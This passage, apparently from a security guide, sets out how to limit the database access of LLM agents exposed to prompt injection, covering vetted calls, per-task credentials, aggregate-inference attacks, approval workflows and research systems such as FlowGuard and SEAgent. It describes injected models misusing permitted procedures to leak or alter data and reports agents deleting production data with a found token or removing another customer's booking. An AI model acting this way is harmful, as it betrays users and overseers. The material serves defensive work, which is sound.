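| SQL Server | CONTROL on the database, or IMPERSONATE on any user | `sys.database_permissions` |
| SQL Server | A server with `xp_cmdshell` or cross-database ownership chaining on, or a database with TRUSTWORTHY on | `sys.configurations`, `sys.databases` |
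| SQL Server | A linked server that maps it to a remote login with wide rights | `sys.servers`, `sys.linked_logins` |

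## Choosing between free-form SQL and vetted calls

An account with none of these privileges can still do everything its ordinary grants allow, so the support desk has to decide what form the model's requests may take. Several arrangements lie between free-form SQL and vetted calls. They differ in how much control an injected model, meaning one that is following planted instructions, still has over its requests.

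### Five interfaces

| Interface | What an injected model can still choose | What people build and maintain | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL on the tables | Tables, columns, filters, values, functions and the order of statements, within the account's grants | Grants and row policies | Only those that need data outside the grants |
| Free-form SELECT on prepared views | The same, but over the views alone | The views, which need changes when the tables or the questions change | Any that need a column or row the views leave out |
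| Typed query tool | Tables, columns and filters from the tool's lists, the values, and the order of calls | The lists, with a description of each table and column | Any that the tool's operations can't express, such as some joins |
| Parameterised queries | Which query to run, its values, and the order of calls | One query for each kind of question | Any that nobody foresaw |
| Stored procedures only | Which procedure to run, its values, and the order of calls | One procedure for each task, with its owner and rights | Any that nobody foresaw |

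With a typed query tool, the model fills in arguments and ordinary software builds the SQL from them. To count November's orders by product, the model would supply the table `orders`, a filter on `placed_on`, the operation "count" and the column to group by.

A parameterised query and a stored procedure look the same to the model, but they need different grants. The tool server holds the text of a parameterised query, and its account needs SELECT on every table in that query. An agent that obtains the account's password can run any SELECT query on those tables. If the account has only EXECUTE on a few procedures, the agent can use the password only to run those procedures. The account behind a typed query tool also needs rights on the tables, so an administrator should keep its grants narrow.

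Google's MCP Toolbox, a tool server for many database systems, lets developers define a parameterised query in a configuration file:

```yaml
kind: tools
name: orders_for_ticket
type: postgres-sql
source: support-db
description: Lists recent orders by the person who wrote a ticket.
parameters:
  - name: ticket_id
    type: integer
    description: The ticket's number
statement: |
  SELECT o.product, o.placed_on
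  FROM tickets AS t
  JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = t.customer_id
  WHERE t.ticket_id = $1
  ORDER BY o.placed_on DESC
  LIMIT 20
```

The model supplies one number and can't change anything else. MCP Toolbox also offers template parameters, which it pastes into the text of the statement before the database receives it. A developer might use one to let the model choose a table. Google's documentation warns that template parameters are prone to SQL injection and recommends giving each one a list of allowed values. Without such a list, the query is no longer a vetted call, because the model writes part of the SQL.

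### Questions that nobody foresaw

The main argument for free-form SQL is that developers can't predict all the data that future tasks will need. Summers and colleagues object to designs that restrict agents to fixed queries for this reason.

In *Thucy*, Theologitis and Suciu (2026) describe a task where such prediction is impossible. Their system checks public claims, such as a city attorney's statement that crime fell in Seattle in 2024, against databases it has never seen. It has to explore the tables, find out how they record dates, and try several queries before it reaches a verdict. It uses the Toolbox's free-form SQL tools and shows the user the queries behind each verdict. On TabFact, a standard test of this skill, it reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. But Theologitis and Suciu assume that the data are trustworthy, and the support desk can't assume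 that about its tickets.

Most database questions need common kinds of queries. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 questions with matching SQL queries for 376 databases. They reduced each query to an outline by removing table names, column names and values. The two most common outlines look up rows with a given value and count the rows in a table. Half of the queries fit 140 outlines and 70% fit 605, but covering 90% takes 2,565.

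These counts are only a rough guide to the work involved. An outline doesn't specify the table, so developers would still have to write a version for each table that needs one. However, the study pools questions from 376 databases, and a single company would need far fewer outlines. The questions also come from benchmarks and generated examples, which may differ from what employees ask. The steep rise probably occurs in practice too, and an agent limited to vetted calls would have to refuse the rarer questions.

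### Accuracy with restricted tools

A restricted interface can also make a model worse at questions it should be able to answer. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that worked through a semantic layer, a vocabulary of business terms that stands between the user and the tables. The agent wrote a structured query in these terms, and a compiler translated it into SQL. The agent then read that SQL and wrote the final statement itself. The agent could see the real names of tables and columns only in the compiler's output.

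Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the compiler with a lookup that only returned the real names. They tested three models on 332 tasks from Spider 2.0-Lite, a benchmark of realistic business databases. The agent solved more tasks with the lookup than with the compiler in all eight settings, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's BigQuery, the success rate was 18.3 percentage points lower with the compiler.

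The compiler's limits probably explain part of this gap. It could join only directly linked tables, and it failed on 67 of 436 predefined business measures in BigQuery. But the agent wrote the final SQL statement in every test, so the comparison is between two aids to free-form SQL. An agent restricted to the compiler could not have worked around these failures.

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) is one of two older studies that tested models without letting them write SQL. It converted questions from the BIRD benchmark into sequences of tool calls. One version offered seven general tools for operations such as filtering, sorting and summing. Across all versions, ten models completed between 7% and 47% of the tasks, and agents that saw the result of each call reached 50%. The team had joined the tables in advance because the models were already struggling without having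 to do the joins themselves.

Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Databases with Function Calling*, had better results with a single typed query tool. The study comes mostly from Weaviate, which sells a search database. Its 315 questions concerned five invented businesses with three small collections of data each, and none needed a join. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eight models, matched the reference query exactly 74.3% of the time. It chose the right collection 96.9% of the time, so most of its errors were in the other arguments. The models had particular trouble deciding whether a phrase called for an exact filter on a text column or a search.

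Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would score higher. A restricted form can also work fairly well if developers train a model for it. *LuthorSQL* (2026) presents a small model that fills slots in a query and correctly answers 68% of BIRD's hidden test questions, taking under a second per question. Its tests cover only English questions and joins along declared links between tables.

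### Whether the database's limits are enough

Supporters of free-form SQL can also argue that the database enforces the account's limits whichever interface the agent uses, so a list of approved queries seems only to add work. That work can be considerable. The most specific version of Live API-Bench needed 1,250 separate functions for 1,257 questions.

The argument is correct about which data the agent can read. But the query that paired every row of two huge tables used only permitted reads, and so did the two totals that revealed one taxpayer's bill. A prompt-injected model can't use `orders_for_ticket` to do either, because the developer has fixed the join and capped the result at 20 rows.

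Narrow account permissions also don't stop a permitted SELECT from returning text with planted instructions to the model. Vetted calls don't prevent this by themselves, since a fixed query that returns the text of ticket 4812 delivers the same instructions. The remedy is to keep text written by outsiders out of the result, for example with a view that omits the column containing it.

Summers and colleagues would rather have the database track where results come from, so that agents can write any query. In their prototype, FlowGuard, administrators write policies about the rows that contribute to a result, and FlowGuard rewrites each query to apply them. The policy against prompt injection relies on a `sanitized` column in every table. The column is false for text from users or agents until a person or a program has checked it, and FlowGuard drops any result that depends on an unchecked row.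 In early tests on a subset of the queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, most took about as long with a policy as without one.

For the support desk, this policy would allow any query on `tickets` without exposing the model to an unchecked ticket, but it would also hide the new tickets the agent is supposed to help with. Another FlowGuard policy requires at least three people behind each row of a public result. That would block a total for a single taxpayer, but FlowGuard checks each query separately, so it could allow both totals in the earlier example if each covered many people.

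### What people can review

The strongest reason to use vetted calls is that a person can read all of them. A support desk with eight fixed queries and two procedures can list everything the agent could do to its data, test each call, and check the list again after a change. Nobody can do that for every statement a model might write. Employees could instead review each statement before it runs, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends letting users override generated SQL in areas such as finance and healthcare. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval of every step impractical, because the number of approval requests grows with the questions, the agent's attempts and the tables involved.

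Vetted calls also behave more consistently. If an analyst asks for last month's revenue twice, a model writing its own SQL may subtract refunds the first time and forget them the second. A fixed query treats refunds the same way each time, and an accountant can approve that treatment in advance. Microsoft makes this argument for its own tool server, reasoning that complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors and the ones users most want from AI.

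Vetted calls are consistent only after the model has chosen a call and its values. The model can still pick the wrong month or the wrong query, and the text filter errors that Shorten and colleagues found are the same kind of mistake. These mistakes are easier to notice than mistakes in SQL, because an employee who doesn't know SQL can still read "revenue, October" next to the answer.

### Harmful values in a permitted call

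Vetted calls don't solve the confused deputy problem, because a model compromised by prompt injection can still run a permitted procedure with harmful values. For example, it could use `set_ticket_status` to put Harbour's tickets on hold one by one.

A vetted call is more dangerous the more freely the model can choose its argument values. Suppose the desk adds a procedure, `add_reply`, that takes a ticket number and some text and publishes the text on the web page. It changes one row per call, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with its SQL. But a prompt-injected model could put anything it has read into the text, where the ticket's author could read it. The procedure is therefore as useful for stealing data as an INSERT grant on `ticket_replies`.

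Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in a design they call plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data. In their example, an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains.

### Designs for a SQL agent

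The principle behind their designs is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper works through ten applications. One is an agent that answers questions from SQL databases and analyses the results in Python, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare four versions of it:

1. The agent has full access to the database and can run any Python code. It is the most useful version and gives no protection.
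2. The model never sees the rows, as in the design described earlier. A malicious user can still mislead it through the question.
3. The Python code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. This doesn't make the agent less useful, but data can still leak through its answers and charts.
4. Users approve each step, or classifiers screen the traffic. Attackers can deceive classifiers, which also block some harmless requests.

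None of these versions replaces free-form SQL with a list of approved queries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see less need to isolate SQL than Python, because SQL is a specialised language and databases have their own access rights. Their reasoning depends on someone having set those rights narrowly.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends stricter limits for a customer service chatbot. In its action-selector design, the model picks from predefined actions, which can include a SQL query with placeholders, and never reads the results. The application shows them directly to the customer. Text planted in the data therefore can't mislead the model, but the chatbot turns away any request its developers didn't foresee. Vetted calls alone would not give the support desk's agent this protection, because it has to read the ticket.

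### What vendors ship and advise

Google offers both kinds of interface. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool for the managed service Cloud SQL that accepts one or more SQL statements, along with a read-only version. MCP Toolbox contains similar ready-made tools. The project's introduction, *MCP Toolbox* (2026), presents them as help for developers and recommends custom tools with predefined logic for production.

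The Toolbox's documentation goes further, calling it "highly dangerous" to let a model run arbitrary queries in production. It says the ready-made tools are typically safe only with a developer in the loop. That isn't enough, since a developer was also at the keyboard in the Supabase demonstration.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* describes a chat agent that looks up customers' orders. If the agent has a general SQL tool, a malicious customer can trick it into showing other people's orders. Google Cloud recommends a narrow tool instead, with the customer's identity set outside the agent's control. MCP Toolbox supports this with authenticated parameters, which it fills in from the user's login token.

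SQL MCP Server, which Microsoft (2026) presented in April as its engine for agents that work with SQL databases, has no option for free-form SQL. The server is part of Data API builder, a product that creates web APIs for databases. Developers list the tables, views and procedures to expose, and state which roles may read or change which fields. The model then uses seven typed tools, such as `read_records` and `update_record`, none of which can alter a table's structure. In a preview version, developers can also turn a stored procedure into a tool with its own name.

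Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) calls the translation of language into SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". Like earlier comparisons that David C criticized, this one wrongly suggests a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A prompt-injected model that can call `update_record` can still write harmful values to any record its role may change.

SQL MCP Server is on by default and exposes every listed object unless a developer excludes it. A company that already uses Data API builder for its website therefore gets a working agent interface when it upgrades to version 1.7. The same role permissions apply, but the company chose them for website code, which, unlike an agent, can't be misled by instructions in customers' text. An administrator should review these permissions before connecting an agent, and switch off tools the agent doesn't need,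 such as `delete_record`.

*BridgeScope*, a toolkit developed at Alibaba by Weng, Liu and colleagues, falls between free-form SQL and vetted calls. It replaces a single tool for all SQL with one for each kind of statement, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`. It offers the model only the tools that match the user's grants and marks the tables that the user can't access. It also checks each statement against the user's rights and any blocked objects before the database receives it.

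The team compared BridgeScope with a common MCP server for PostgreSQL on 300 tasks, half of which changed data, using GPT-4o and Claude 4. Accuracy was about the same, as was token use on tasks the user had the rights to perform. When the user lacked those rights, agents with BridgeScope stopped sooner and used between 30% and 82% fewer tokens. The largest reduction came when Claude 4 acted for a read-only user who asked for a change. It used 2,194 tokens on average instead of 12,109, because the missing `update` tool made it clear at once that the task was impossible.

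An agent that stops early also produces fewer refused queries, which leaves a cleaner log. But BridgeScope does little to limit a model that has been prompt-injected, because `select` accepts any query the model writes, even if it calls a function that changes data. Weng and colleagues report that BridgeScope blocked every unauthorised operation they tried, but they publish no figures for these tests.

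BridgeScope also has a tool that passes query results directly to another program, so the model never reads them. Weng and colleagues built it for large volumes of data. With the tool, both agents completed all 30 tasks that involved training machine-learning models on a 20,000-row table, but they completed none without it. The tool would also keep text planted in those rows away from the model.

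### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whether the task changes data, whether the model reads text that outsiders can write, and how varied the questions are.

The agent should make changes through stored procedures, whatever interface it uses for reading. A task usually needs only a few kinds of change, so the procedures take little work to write, and a mistaken change does more harm than a mistaken query. Each procedure should change one record and take its values from a short list where possible. If a value has to be free text that outsiders will read, a person should approve it first.

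For reading, the other two conditions decide:

| | A few predictable questions | Varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| **The model reads outsiders' text** | Vetted calls, with the ticket or customer set outside the model's control | Free-form SELECT, only on data that the text's author could see anyway |
| **The model reads no such text** | Parameterised queries, or views if they are less work | Free-form SELECT on prepared views |

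Some tasks require both asking varied questions about every customer and reading what strangers have written. None of the five interfaces makes that combination safe, so the desk should divide the work to ensure that no single model does both.

Any text column can contain planted instructions, even a short one such as a ticket's subject line or a company name that visitors type into a sign-up form. An administrator should therefore classify a task by the columns its queries return rather than by the names of the tables.

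### Three tasks at the support desk

**Explaining a ticket.** An employee asks what the author of ticket 4812 wants and has ordered. The model must read a stranger's text, but the questions hardly vary between tickets, so two fixed queries are enough, one for the ticket and one for its author's orders. The tool server should take the ticket number from the page the employee has open, so that the model can't request another ticket. If the ticket contained injected instructions, a model that followed them could then read only that ticket and its author's orders. With free-form SELECT under Harbour's account, it could also read the orders of the author's 199 colleagues.

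The employee will sometimes ask something else, such as whether anyone else at Harbour has reported the same fault. If this happens often, a developer can add a query that returns the number of similar tickets without their text.

**Replying and changing the status.** This task changes data after the model has read the ticket. The agent gets `set_ticket_status` and a second procedure that saves a reply as an unpublished draft. Both work only on the open ticket. The employee reads the draft before publishing it. Text planted in the ticket could still lead the model to write a misleading draft or put that ticket on hold, but both are easy to undo.

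For a weekly report, a manager might ask which clients sent the most tickets, then whether those clients had bought a particular product, then how both figures compare with last year. Nobody can list such questions in advance, and few of them require the text of a ticket, so the agent can write its own SELECT statements on views that contain dates, statuses, companies and products, but no text written by outsiders.

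The manager will eventually ask what customers are complaining about, and the agent can't answer that from these views. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a suitable design called map-reduce. A separate model with no tools reads one ticket at a time and returns a category, such as "billing" or "login". Ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't on the list and saves the rest in a column that the reporting agent can count. A planted instruction could at worst put its own ticket in the wrong category, though somebody who submits hundreds of tickets could still distort the totals.

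## Least privilege for an account that can be injected

Least privilege normally means granting a program exactly the permissions its job requires, as with the payroll program mentioned earlier. This works because the job stays the same and the program uses those permissions only in the ways its developers coded.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job is open-ended and text in the data can redirect it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once, with its access policy set by a user who may know little about security rather than by a developer. An administrator who tries to cover every question an employee might ask will end up granting access to nearly everything.

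David C cites a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For a database account, the rule affects whose rights the agent has, which rights it may hold together, how long it holds them and how its changes take effect.

### Rights that follow the person served

A shared service account gives every request the same rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other cyber security agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August an AI assistant working in an Australian gym's booking system removed another customer from a waiting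 list to get its user a place, and could not undo the change. Limiting the assistant to its user's own bookings would have prevented the removal.

At the support desk, the agent should have only the rights that the employee who asks and the ticket's author both have. None of the three database systems computes these shared rights by itself, so the tool server has to do it. It checks that the employee may work on Harbour's tickets, then opens a session that the database confines to Harbour, using any of the methods described earlier for passing on an identity.

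The tool server has to check permissions again for every task. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit the old decision after it should have changed. The main drawback is that the tool server can no longer keep one open connection for everybody.

### Rights that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits rights by combination. Until models can reliably refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

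- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison's "lethal trifecta" covers only the theft of data, but Meta's rule also covers changes to it. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomes that addition and considers the rule the best practical advice available as long as no defence against prompt injection is reliable.

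The rule is too lenient for an agent that reads strangers' tickets and can update any ticket but has no access to private data. This agent complies with the rule, but a planted instruction could still make it close every ticket. The support desk therefore also needs the limits on individual changes. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In a database, the dangerous combination consists of three grants. The account can read text that outsiders write, read private data, and write where outsiders can read. An administrator can record in a small table, here called `exposure`, which tables belong in each group. This PostgreSQL query then lists the accounts with all three rights:

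```sql
SELECT r.rolname
FROM pg_roles AS r CROSS JOIN exposure AS e
WHERE r.rolcanlogin AND NOT r.rolsuper
GROUP BY r.rolname
HAVING bool_or(e.outsiders_write
         AND has_any_column_privilege(r.oid, e.tbl, 'SELECT'))
   AND bool_or(e.private
         AND has_any_column_privilege(r.oid, e.tbl, 'SELECT'))
   AND bool_or(e.outsiders_read
         AND has_any_column_privilege(r.oid, e.tbl, 'INSERT, UPDATE'));
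```

The `exposure` table should also include views. The query ignores row-level security, so somebody has to check each account it returns. In SQL Server, the administrator can test each user with `HAS_PERMS_BY_NAME`. In MySQL, the privilege tables of `INFORMATION_SCHEMA` contain the same information, but the administrator has to add the rights that come from roles.

Splitting the rights among three accounts achieves nothing if one model has tools for all of them, because the rows all end up in its context. Each account needs its own model session. Planted text can also spread through the database. If one agent writes ticket summaries into a `notes` column that a reporting agent reads, a stranger's instruction may reach the second agent in the first one's words. Summers and colleagues describe such indirect routes, through several harmless queries, as a common source of prompt injection.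 Free text from an agent that reads outsiders' text should therefore be treated as outsiders' text. The drawback is that some tasks need two agents, which can pass each other only numbers and values from fixed lists.

### What an account can learn from totals

An account can disclose a private value it has no right to read. Suppose the support desk's agent may calculate averages over `orders` but can't see individual rows. One query shows that ten customers of a company spent 500 on average, and another shows that nine of them spent 450 on average. The ten spent 5,000 in total and the nine spent 4,050, so the tenth customer spent 950. *Data Agents Under Attack* found that agents sometimes plan such a series of queries themselves.

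A common defence is a minimum group size, which blocks totals and averages over too few people. Summers and colleagues take their minimum of three from a US federal standard for public reports, and both averages in the example would pass it. A minimum of ten would block the second average, but the same subtraction works with groups of 100 and 99. A better rule would also refuse groups that leave out only a few people, though statisticians have known since the 1970s that carefully chosen overlapping groups can get around that too.

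It is safer to fix the groups in advance, so that the agent can't choose whom an average includes:

```sql
CREATE VIEW spending_by_company AS
  SELECT c.company,
         date_trunc('month', o.placed_on) AS month,
         sum(o.price) / count(DISTINCT o.customer_id) AS average_spending
  FROM orders AS o
  JOIN customers AS c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
  WHERE o.placed_on < date_trunc('month', now())
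  GROUP BY c.company, date_trunc('month', o.placed_on)
  HAVING count(DISTINCT o.customer_id) >= 10;
```

Each order counts towards only one row of this view, so subtracting one row from another doesn't isolate a customer. The view leaves out the current month because someone could otherwise compare the average before and after a single purchase. A second view could undo this protection if it gave each company's yearly total, because the agent could subtract the visible months and recover a month that the first view hid. Administrators should therefore review these views together. The same design works in MySQL and SQL Server with their own date functions.

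If analysts need to choose their own groups, a query budget can limit how many totals each person may request. The budget has to apply to each person, because a per-session limit resets with every new session. MySQL can cap an account's statements per hour. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can't, so the tool server has to keep count. A budget works best against long searches, such as guessing a masked salary by narrowing a range. It does little against the example above, which took only two queries, and a diligent analyst may use it up through ordinary work.

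A more exact check would compare the customers counted in each new total with those counted in earlier totals. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) mentions an older system, DataLawyer, whose rules can refer to earlier queries, but DataLawyer more than doubled the running time of every query.

### Credentials for a single task

The PocketOS agent could delete the production data because it found a powerful token in a file. Issuing a credential for a single task and keeping it out of the agent's reach prevents this, however capable the model is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could reassign an employee's rights for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the rights when it assigns the task.

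In PostgreSQL, a script could create a login for a task on one of Harbour's tickets:

```sql
CREATE ROLE task_90417 LOGIN PASSWORD 'a long random value'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 14:30+00' CONNECTION LIMIT 1
  IN ROLE company_agents;
INSERT INTO agent_companies (account, company)
  VALUES ('task_90417', 'Harbour');
```

The expiry time applies only to the password, so it prevents new logins but doesn't end an open session. The script must also close the session and drop the role. MySQL counts password lifetimes in days, so the script has to lock or drop the account instead. In SQL Server, it can disable the login. These steps don't end open sessions either. Revoking a grant takes effect sooner in PostgreSQL and SQL Server, which check each statement against the current grants. MySQL does the same for table grants, but changes to global privileges affect only new connections.

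The login should also stay out of the model's context and out of any file or variable that the agent's code can read. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a vault that does this for web services. The agent's code names a connection, and the vault adds the credential to the request. In the test, the code completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. The test covered a single vendor's product in the researchers' own environment. A vault doesn't limit what an agent does through the connection, so the account still needs narrow grants.

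The script needs the right to create roles, which makes its own login a valuable target. It can also misjudge which rights a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. The support desk can avoid such requests by taking the ticket number from the page the employee has open and creating the login before any model reads the ticket.

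The agent shouldn't choose among several credentials. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a tool with excessive rights in more than 30% of cases, although a narrower one would have been enough.

### Changes that another account approves

A procedure such as `set_ticket_status` limits each change to one ticket, but a misled model can still make that change. If a change is hard to undo, the agent can submit a proposal for another account to apply. In PostgreSQL:

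```sql
CREATE TABLE proposals (
  proposal_id bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  ticket_id   bigint NOT NULL,
  new_status  text NOT NULL CHECK (new_status IN ('waiting', 'closed')),
  proposed_by name NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  approved_by name
);
GRANT INSERT (ticket_id, new_status) ON proposals TO company_agents;
```

The agent can fill in only two columns, so it can't approve a proposal or submit one in another account's name. The table has no foreign key to `tickets`, because foreign key errors would reveal which ticket numbers exist. Only employees' accounts may run the procedure that applies the change. The procedure first checks that the ticket belongs to the proposer's company. SQL Server can't grant INSERT on single columns, so there the agent would add proposals through a procedure that accepts only these two values.

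Employees should use a login that the agent can't reach to approve its proposals. A coding agent that can use an employee's browser, for example, might approve its own request. The approval page should show the old and new values directly from the database rather than rely on the model's explanation, because a ticket that misled the model would also make its explanation misleading.

A fixed rule can approve routine changes. Summers tested one on 1,000 record status updates, 30% of which were forbidden. Both the rule and GPT-5.2, which judged each update from a description of the permitted steps, stopped every forbidden change and allowed every valid one. The rule was about 100 times faster. It also can't be persuaded to allow a forbidden change, whereas the test didn't check whether GPT-5.2 could be, because it included no attempt to mislead the model.

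### Limits on time and resources

A permitted query can still occupy the server for hours. All three systems can limit this, but an agent that writes free-form SQL can change some of the limits.

| System | Limit | What it restricts | Can the agent's SQL change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `statement_timeout` | The running time of a statement | Yes |
| PostgreSQL | `temp_file_limit` | Disk space for large sorts and joins | No |
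| PostgreSQL | `CONNECTION LIMIT` on a role | Simultaneous sessions | No |
| MySQL | `max_execution_time` | The running time of a SELECT | Yes |
| MySQL | `MAX_QUERIES_PER_HOUR`, `MAX_UPDATES_PER_HOUR` and `MAX_USER_CONNECTIONS` on an account | Statements per hour, changes per hour and simultaneous sessions | No |
| SQL Server | `QUERY_GOVERNOR_COST_LIMIT` | Queries with a high estimated cost | Yes |
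| SQL Server | Resource Governor | Processor time, memory and simultaneous requests | No |

These answers assume that the account has no administrative privileges. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can set a default `statement_timeout` for the agent's role, but the role can override it for a session or change its own default. The setting still helps against accidentally slow queries. To enforce a time limit, the tool server should send PostgreSQL a cancel request when the limit is reached. If it only stops waiting, the query may continue running. A separate monitoring account can also cancel long-running queries.

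MySQL's hourly limits count statements, regardless of how much work each one requires, so a query that pairs every row of two huge tables counts as one. If users share an account, one person can also use up the limit for everyone else.

Resource Governor suits agents best because SQL Server assigns each session to a group at login, and the session can't switch groups afterwards. The function that assigns the group should use the login name, because clients can choose the application and host names they report. Administrators should also test the limit on processor time per request, because by default SQL Server only records an event when a request exceeds it. SQL Server stops the request only if a trace flag, a special server setting, is turned on.

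None of these limits stops a model from making hundreds of lightweight queries in a loop, so the tool server should limit calls per task.

### Data flow control

Grants determine which tables an account may read. Data flow control, the idea behind FlowGuard, instead restricts which stored values may contribute to a result. Summers and colleagues write their rule against prompt injection as a formula:

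∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v)

Here D is the database, Q is the agent's query, o is a row of the result, v is a stored value, and ⇝ means "contributes to". Somebody or something must check every stored value that contributes to any row of the result before the result can go into the model's prompt.

To apply such a rule, the system needs each row's provenance, meaning the stored rows that produced it. Provenance can be written like an algebraic expression. If a customer row c joins two order rows, o₁ and o₂, and the query adds up the orders, the result's provenance is c × o₁ + c × o₂. A database may run the steps of the same query in a different sequence and produce c × (o₁ + o₂) instead. The rules apply to the expanded form, so the sequence doesn't affect the outcome.

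Recording provenance for every row can slow queries enormously. FlowGuard avoids this by building the rule into the rewritten query. If the agent counts tickets by status, the result is roughly:

```sql
SELECT status, count(*)
FROM tickets
GROUP BY status
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

This example also shows a weakness in the prototype, which marks whole rows as checked or unchecked although the formula refers to values. A single unchecked open ticket makes the count of open tickets disappear, even though a count can't carry an instruction to the model. The protection is also no more reliable than the check that sets the mark.

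The later version in *Data Flow Control* handles more kinds of query and supports rules on inserts and updates. Summers tested it on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server but not MySQL, and found almost no slowdown on average. It doesn't yet support negation, recursion or window functions, which compare a row with its neighbours. It rewrites queries before they reach the database, so an agent that can log in to the database directly can bypass it. Like FlowGuard, it checks each query separately.

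Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, apply the same checks to an agent's tool calls. Their system treats each call as a new row in a table and checks where its arguments came from. A shopping agent may reorder a product if the product's number comes from the user's order history, but not if it comes from an advertisement in an email. Across four benchmarks and five open models, the attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

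On AgentDyn, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, the response to a violation affected how many tasks the agent completed. Stopping at the first violation reduced the share of completed tasks by 36.2 percentage points, and a general warning reduced it by 10.5 points. A message that named the broken rule and the permitted sources raised it by 6.5 points compared with no defence.

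A language model drafted most of these rules, and some were strict enough to block safe actions. When an attacker's instruction was in the same document as information the task needed, the system also relied on a model to detect instructions in the text. Those checks may fail against a determined attacker. Willison describes a study of 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt their text broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The rules that check only where a value came from don't depend on a model's judgement, so rewording an instruction won't defeat them.

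### Mandatory access control for agents

With ordinary grants, an object's owner decides who may use it. With mandatory access control, central rules apply to everyone, and neither users nor programs can change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control system for agents.

SEAgent gives each tool labels that include whether its output is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are. It records which tool results have reached each agent and checks this record against its rules before every tool call. Its main rule against prompt injection blocks a sensitive change if the agent requesting it has received unfiltered text from outside.

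On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in 39.14% of cases and against SEAgent in none. In a separate test without attacks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks with one or two tools and two of the tasks with three or more (5.13%). Both blocked tasks involved Wikipedia, which was labeled as unfiltered text.

SEAgent's labels belong to tools and don't change while the agent works, which is a problem for a general `run_query` tool that can read either a harmless order or a stranger's ticket. Labeling the tool's output untrustworthy makes SEAgent block sensitive changes after every query, while labeling it trustworthy lets planted instructions through. The support desk would need separate tools for the two kinds of data, each with its own database account.

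Grants are still necessary because SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas a database rejects any action without a grant. The strict rule would also prevent the agent from changing a ticket's status after reading the ticket. The support desk could instead have SEAgent ask the employee, but the protection would again depend on a person's attention.

### Objections

Employees who see 50 approval requests a day may stop reading them and approve everything. Meta says its rule can fail when users confirm blindly, and Summers and colleagues cite approval fatigue as a reason not to rely on human checks of every action. SEAgent lets users choose "Always allow this pattern", so one careless click can create a permanent exception.

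The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Fixed rules can approve routine changes, and changes that are easy to undo may need no approval. The support desk can also check its log for approvals that provide little protection, such as 300 in a row by one employee at two seconds each. It should then either write a rule for that change or remove the agent's ability to propose it.

Even if separate accounts for companies and tasks number in the thousands, an administrator needs to maintain grants only on the shared role, `company_agents`, and a script can create and remove the accounts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that rights for individual tasks are feasible because software can assign them. The script still needs maintenance, and a mistake in it affects every account it creates. A company with one agent and a few predictable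 questions may do better with two or three permanent accounts.

Narrow rights will make the agent less useful. It will sometimes refuse a reasonable request, and frustrated employees may ask for the old shared account back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging such controls by the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users they cause, as well as by the attacks they stop.

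Some of the loss is avoidable. The AgentDyn results suggest that specific error messages help agents find a permitted way to finish the task. The support desk's tool server could reply that the session covers only Harbour and that a reporting tool handles questions about all clients. The message should not mention anything the account isn't allowed to know.

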